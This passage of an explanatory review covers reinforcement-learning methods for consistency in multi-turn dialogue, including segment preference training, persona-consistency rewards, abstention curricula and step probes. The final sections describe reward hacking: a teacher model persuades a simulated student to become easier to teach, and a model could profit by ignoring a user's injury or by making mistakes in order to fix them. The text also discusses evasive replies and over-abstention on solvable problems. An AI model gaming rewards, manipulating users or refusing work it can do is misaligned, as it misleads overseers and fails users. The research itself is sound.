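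When a conversation fails to achieve the character's goal, GPT-4o finds the turn that went wrong. The trained model restarts from just before that turn and produces five new versions. If the best of these beats the original, GPT-4o selects the part responsible for the improvement, and the software takes a part of the same length from the failed version. In the camping example, Isabelle originally pushes for a nearby campsite. In the better version, she agrees to visit a park and suggests one easy night of camping later. The training pair covers this proposal and the replies that follow, but not the closing pleasantries.

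The segments have equal lengths so that an unknown constant, c, which is part of each turn's reward in Kong and colleagues' version of the method, cancels out. Comparing three turns with three gives 3c − 3c = 0, but comparing three with one leaves 2c in the formula. Kong and colleagues tested different lengths, with the same trained model playing both characters.

| Turns from the worse version | Turns from the better version | Goal score out of 10 |
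|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | The same number | 8.56 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | Training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Training collapsed |

The model scored 7.81 before preference training, and the better of the two whole-conversation methods reached 8.29. When GPT-4o played the other character, the advantage over that method shrank from 0.27 to 0.11 points (8.13 against 8.02). When the trained model plays both characters, its score may rise partly because its partner has become easier to persuade. The results come from a single test run, so the 0.11-point difference is weak evidence.

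A segment suits the runner's problem. Both versions could share the advice to run three times a week and differ from the timetable onwards. Training would affect the timetable and any replies that build on it, but not the earlier advice. But this requires finding the error first. GPT-4o looked for turns that mattered to a character's goal, so it might miss a contradiction that the runner never noticed.

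### Rewarding consistency directly

These methods leave it to the judge or reward model to define a good conversation, so they improve consistency only if that definition includes it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used consistency itself as the reward in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They were training language models to simulate users, and language models are bad at staying in character. A simulated patient with depression, for example, may act cured after a few turns of advice.

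They defined three measures, each based on yes-or-no decisions by a model judge.

- **Prompt-to-line** is the share of the simulator's lines that fit the description of its character. If two of ten lines conflict with it, the score is 0.8.
- **Line-to-line** checks each line after the first against all the simulator's earlier lines. A line scores 0 if it conflicts with any of them and 1 otherwise. If one of the nine lines checked fails, the score is 8/9, or about 0.89.
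- **Q&A** uses questions about the character, such as whether a patient feels comfortable in crowds. After each turn, a model answers them from the conversation, and a judge compares the answers with those implied by the description. With five questions and ten turns, 45 matching answers out of 50 give 0.9.

Before training, the simulators rarely contradicted their own lines, except for Llama-8B as a patient, which scored only 0.68 on the line-to-line measure. They were less consistent with the description, with prompt-to-line scores as low as 0.51. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore used only the prompt-to-line measure as a reward. The judge scored each line during the conversation, and PPO raised the probability of lines that fitted the description, given the whole conversation up to that point.

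Llama-3.1-8B's prompt-to-line score rose by 58.5% in open-ended chat, 20.6% when the model played a student and 37.6% when it played a patient. The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction in inconsistency of over 55%, but a reduction in inconsistency is not the same quantity as a rise in the score. If the open-ended score started at 0.62, as in the paper's earlier measurements, a 58.5% increase would bring it to about 0.98, and the share of lines that didn't fit the prompt would fall from 38% to about 2%.

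The main results use the same measure that served as the reward, which makes the size of this effect less surprising. They don't show whether contradictions between lines also became rarer. Human ratings of ten conversations supported the improvement, and the judge agreed with human raters more often than the raters agreed with each other (80% versus 73% on average, according to the paper's tables).

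The prompt-to-line measure could help an assistant remain a cautious coach if a system message describes that role. It would miss inconsistencies in the runner's timetable, since no system message specifies how often she should run. The line-to-line measure could detect them, but comparing every pair of replies takes much more computation in a long conversation.

Developers can also add consistency to an ordinary preference reward. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, did this for a speech model described in the *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The main reward comes from a reward model that compares each candidate reply with a reference reply. The reward model also scores the candidate against explicit rubrics, including whether it stays coherent across turns and faithful to what the user said earlier. In human tests of live conversation, the finished system scored 10 points higher than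 its closest competitor. How much the rubrics contributed is unknown, because StepFun also trained the system on large amounts of dialogue and character data and didn't report a version without the rubrics.

### Rewarding a model for waiting

Some inconsistency starts when a model guesses too early, as when Laban and colleagues' simulated users revealed a problem piece by piece. Chen and colleagues' single-turn anchors make such guesses less likely to remain in the final reply. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the guess by rewarding models for recognizing that they don't have enough information.

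In most of the training conversations, the model eventually receives every fact and earns 1 point if its final answer is correct. In the others, the software withholds some facts, and the model earns 1 point if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". Earlier replies earn nothing directly. A premature guess hurts the model's score only by making a correct final answer less likely, so the model has to learn from the outcome to avoid guessing too early.

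At first, the model rarely succeeds in long conversations, so it has little to learn from. Training therefore starts with complete problems, then splits them into two pieces. It adds another piece, up to a total of five, whenever the average reward reaches 80% of its initial level.

Before training, Qwen3-8B kept 62.6% of its accuracy when a request came in pieces instead of all at once. After training, it kept 75.1%, and the share of unsolvable requests it recognized rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Training used only mathematics and programming, but the improvement carried over to database queries given in pieces, where accuracy rose from 46.1% to 63.2%. Training the model instead to imitate answers from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed how much accuracy it kept (62.7%).

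The balance between the two rewards is delicate, as a test with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B shows.

| Share of training conversations with missing facts | Accuracy kept when requests come in pieces | Unsolvable requests recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model more willing to guess. When half of the conversations had missing facts, the model abstained so readily that it failed on problems it could have solved.

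This reward also gives a useful question no more credit than a bare "Abstain". If the runner asks how often to train, the assistant should ask about any injuries, and refusing to answer wouldn't help her. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a related aim and uses a reward for curiosity, intended for users whose history the assistant knows little about.

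### How a consistency reward can backfire

A reward for consistency alone favours vague replies, especially after a mistake. If the assistant has recommended three runs a week and later five, any further number conflicts with at least one of those statements. A judge that applies the line-to-line definition literally would give 0 both to an honest correction and to a repetition of the mistake, but 1 to a reply that avoids the subject. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may penalize justified changes in a simulated person. The problem is more serious for an assistant, because users rely on its corrections.

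Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in a reward based on a model's internal activity. Other researchers had trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from this activity whether a model's answer is correct. Probes take little enough compute to judge every step an agent takes, but researchers had tested them mainly on inputs without earlier mistakes. Kim and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B histories that contained an error, followed by a step that either continued smoothly from the error or did the right thing and so conflicted with the history.

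Probes that read the model's hidden states (its internal representation of the text) did no better than chance, and some did worse, ranking the continued error above the repair. They seemed to measure whether a step fitted what came before. Fit is a good guide to correctness when the earlier steps are correct, but rewarding it would teach a model to persist in its mistakes. Probes that read the model's attention (which parts of the input it draws on) usually identified the repairs.

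PAIR combines the two kinds of probe, using attention to correct the hidden-state score. On a benchmark of tasks that require several software tools, agents trained with PAIR succeeded 24.9% of the time, compared with 18.5% for agents rewarded only for the final result. Agents trained with the most basic hidden-state probe succeeded 13.7% of the time, so a misleading reward at every step may be worse than no reward until the end. However, the results varied by about 4 to 6 points between training runs, and the agents were using tools, not giving advice.

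A better reward would treat corrections separately. Suppose the assistant loses 5 points for a contradiction and regains 3 for a justified, openly acknowledged correction. Contradicting itself and then correcting the mistake would leave it at −2, which is better than leaving the mistake (−5) but worse than never making it (0). If it regained more than 5 points for a correction, it could raise its score by making mistakes on purpose and then fixing them. A separate score for whether the runner got a usable plan would discourage vague replies. None of these studies tested such a combination.

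### Training with simulated users

Learning from outcomes requires a huge number of conversations, so all of these methods train with simulated users or prepared messages. A policy can then exploit the simulator's weaknesses. Abdulhai and colleagues describe earlier attempts to train teachers with a simulated student meant to have a fixed learning style. The student was easily persuaded to adopt a style that was easier to teach, so the teacher could earn a high reward without adapting to the student. This is reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Training on the whole conversation doesn't prevent it, and a longer conversation gives the teacher more chances to persuade the student. Education Dialogue also rewards a teacher for lessons with a simulated student, so it may have the same problem.

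Forgetful simulators cause a different problem. If the simulated runner stops mentioning her knee and welcomes a five-run timetable, the assistant may get a high score for ignoring the injury. Prepared messages avoid this, but they can't respond to the assistant. In Li, Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model gets the next piece of the problem whatever it says, so it gains nothing by asking a good question.

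Some evidence suggests that training with varied partners helps. Kong and colleagues' model reached a goal score of 7.96 against GPT-4o when trained only on conversations with itself, 7.88 when trained only on conversations with GPT-4o, and 8.13 when trained on both. REFUEL also did well when the user's questions were fixed in advance from existing datasets. On HH-RLHF conversations, it beat the original model 82.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best alternative.

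Abdulhai and colleagues made simulated users more consistent, which should make them harder to manipulate. But real people forget things, change their minds and sometimes give in too easily, and an assistant has to cope with that too. The researchers kept the assistant fixed while they trained the simulated users, so it remains unknown whether practising with more consistent users would make an assistant better at talking to real ones.
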